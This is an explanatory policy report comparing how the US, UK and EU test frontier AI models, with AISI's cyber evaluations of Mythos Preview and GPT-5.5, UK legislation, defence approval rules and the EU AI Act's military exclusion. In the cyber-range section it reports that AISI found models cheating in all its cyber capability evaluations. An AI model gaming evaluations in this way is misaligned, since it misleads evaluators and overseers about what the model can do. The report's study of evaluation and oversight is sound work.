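### How AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

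The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release and publishes results on named American models, including its 2026 cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was a step up from earlier frontier models.

One of the two kinds of test was a set of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as taking software apart to see how it works, attacking websites and finding vulnerabilities. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

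The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. *The Last Ones*, the 32-step company network that CAISSI and AISI later used for Kimi K3, is one of two. The other, *Cooling Tower*, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI reports these numbers of complete attacks in ten attempts:

| Range | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
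| The Last Ones | 6 | 3 |
| Cooling Tower | 3 | No complete attack reported |

No model had completed Cooling Tower before. But ten attempts per model on The Last Ones are too few to rank the two with much confidence. If they were equally able and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

Mythos Preview's range results came from a newer version of the model than the one in AISI's first report. AISI warns that its estimates can change considerably with later versions of the same model. A British ministry that relied on the first report could therefore have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name.

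The scores also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each doubling of computing power improved performance by roughly the same amount. The researchers saw no plateau.

The ranges are also easier to attack than well-defended networks because, as in the Kimi K3 test, they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the records before trusting a score.

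### What AISI can't demand

AISI depends on voluntary agreements. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

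The committee wants a law in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that the regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit deployment. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks were acceptable.

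Keeping the two bodies apart seems sensible. Developers may show the AI Security Institute (AISI) more because it can't punish them, and AISI appears to value this position. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AISI is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. But companies could still become more guarded with AISI if a regulator relied on its evidence.

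The UK government may gain a narrower power sooner, through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that it proposed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

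Miller's *Cyber security* describes a more limited power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller runs a security business and wants the bill to go further. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. If Miller's reading is right, the clause would help investigators after an accident but would not give AISI a model before release. On 1 December, IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as upcoming.

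### Who approves a British defence use?

The Ministry of Defence has its own rules, JSP 936. Part 1, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is a departmental directive, not a statute. The ministry calls it the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence* summarises its five ethical principles, which require people in defence to consider a system's effects on humans, keep clear human responsibility for its results, understand how it works, reduce bias and harm, and make sure it is reliable and secure. The four American criteria in NSPM-11 cover reliability and control more exactly but don't require anyone to weigh the system's effects on people.

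The UK Ministry of Defence assesses an AI system's ethical risks, and the result determines how senior the approver must be. Planning staff could presumably get approval at a lower level for a system that summarises logistics reports than for one that helps choose targets. Each major defence organisation has also appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

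Linking the approver's rank to the risk is a good idea. OMB's rule for American civilian agencies has the decision made at the lowest appropriate level, which could mean a fairly junior official decides whether to accept a serious risk. But Part 2 of JSP 936, the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, isn't public, so outsiders can't check how the ministry would rate the planning tool.

The senior officers also work for organisations that want to use AI. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter the government published in June, stresses how quickly models are improving and how they speed up decisions on the battlefield. No public document seems to require the ministry to get an AISI result before approving a system. AISI could therefore find a serious weakness in a model without anyone having to reopen a defence approval.

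### What has become of joint US-UK testing?

The American and British institutes agreed to work together in April 2024. IT Pro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reports that they planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and were considering staff exchanges. They went beyond that plan by jointly testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and reported on the tests in November and December 2024.

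The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how both institutes helped Anthropic and OpenAI find and fix vulnerabilities in 2025. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both institutes in May 2026. The institutes' latest joint report on a named model, in July, was about Kimi K3. It was the easiest kind of model to test together because its weights are public, so neither institute needed permission.

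In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

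AISI did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of US organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic declined twice within a month to submit a model. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI had also tested Mythos 5 while access was restricted to selected US organisations.

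These cases don't necessarily contradict the American official. The US government reviewed Mythos 5 before AISI tested it, and also reviewed Astra. The simplest explanation is that Britain gets American models only after the US government has reviewed them and is satisfied, and that Mythos 5.1 never reached that stage. Officials haven't published the policy, so this is a guess.

Access improved within weeks. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that AISI was working with the US government on the testing. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so it had also regained access to Anthropic's newest model. Narayan warned that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about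 the permanence of any outcome".

A British law on access would have been of limited use in September. The Commons committee concedes that most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Britain could ban the sale of untested models there, but a ban would put little pressure on a company that isn't selling the model in Britain.

### The European Union's military exclusion

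The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by use and general-purpose models by capability. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that companies or governments supply or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept this exclusion.

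Recital 24 explains how the word "exclusively" applies to products with several customers. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act, and its provider must comply. The Act does not apply to a defence ministry's use of that system for defence. If the ministry lends a purely military planning tool to a civilian flood-relief agency, even temporarily, the tool comes under the Act, and whoever uses it for flood relief must ensure it complies.

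Suppose an American developer sells the same model in Europe to a defence ministry and a hospital. One software company builds a planning tool on it for the ministry, and another builds a tool that helps the hospital decide which emergency patients to treat first.

| Layer | Defence ministry | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer's duties apply, and the EU's AI Office may evaluate the model | The same |
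| System built on the model | Outside the Act if its purpose is exclusively military | High-risk rules from 2 December 2027, with national supervision |
| Use | The member state's own defence rules | The hospital must monitor the tool and provide human oversight |

The developer still has its duties after selling the model to the ministry, because the model is also on the civilian market. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

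EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the earlier US threshold, poses "systemic risk" unless the developer successfully argues otherwise. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then.

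The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developer and can demand documents from it. The office can also evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and require access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

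The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion that refused access could face a fine of up to €600 million.

None of this lets the AI Office inspect the ministry's planning tool. The office can evaluate the underlying model and might find that it is easy to hijack, which would matter to the planners too. But the Act doesn't require the ministry to respond to that finding. It is unclear whether a withdrawal order would affect a copy already running on the ministry's classified servers. The ministry could probably keep using it, since the Act leaves national security to the member states.

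The hospital's tool is used for emergency patient triage, which is on the Act's high-risk list. The company that builds it will have to manage risks, keep records and show that the tool is accurate enough for its purpose. If the tool counts as a medical device, medical device law already applies, and the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. A national authority normally supervises the tool, but the AI Office may do so if the model's developer also built the tool.

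The Act doesn't expressly address a model sold only to defence ministries, because the exclusion refers to AI systems. The developer could reasonably argue that applying the model rules would defeat the exclusion's purpose. Few leading developers are likely to test this argument, because they also want civilian customers.

### Comparing the three arrangements

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
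|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model? | CAISSI, and NSA for classified cyber tests | AISI, with help from NCSC | The developer, with the AI Office able to run its own evaluation |
| Can officials compel access? | Not under the voluntary agreements or Executive Order 14409 | No | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| What do they publish? | Methods and some reports, mainly on Chinese models | Methods and results for named models, including American ones | Developers publish a training-data summary; most other documentation is confidential |
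| Who signs for defence use? | An authorizing official for the system's security; commanders answer for its use | An official whose seniority depends on the ethical risk | Whoever the member state's rules name |

The EU has the strongest legal power, but it applies only if the developer places the model on the EU market. Mythos 5.1, which went only to American organisations, would probably have been beyond the AI Office's reach, as it was beyond AISI's. The power is more useful for a model that European hospitals and companies already use, because the developer can't end an investigation by withdrawing its cooperation. The power has been enforceable for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how often the AI Office will test models itself or how good its tests will be.

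Britain does best at publishing its evaluations. A hospital or small company can read how well a named American model attacked a simulated network and what the simulation left out. AISI also published a detailed account of an accident in its own testing. Other governments can use these reports, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that Burnham is now offering those governments AISI's expertise directly. An EU member state without its own specialists could use that help to test a model for its defence ministry, which the AI Office has no mandate to do.

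The United States has the best access to unreleased American models and to classified knowledge of how attackers work. It also has the clearest rule about who accepts a system's security risk. A European defence ministry that buys the same model may not know whether NSA tested it or what NSA found.

There is little evidence about defence use. The UK doesn't publish how many systems its defence approvers have refused, and the EU has no overall record because its member states decide separately. There seems to be no public case of a defence ministry rejecting a model, or changing how it used one, because of a civilian evaluator's finding.
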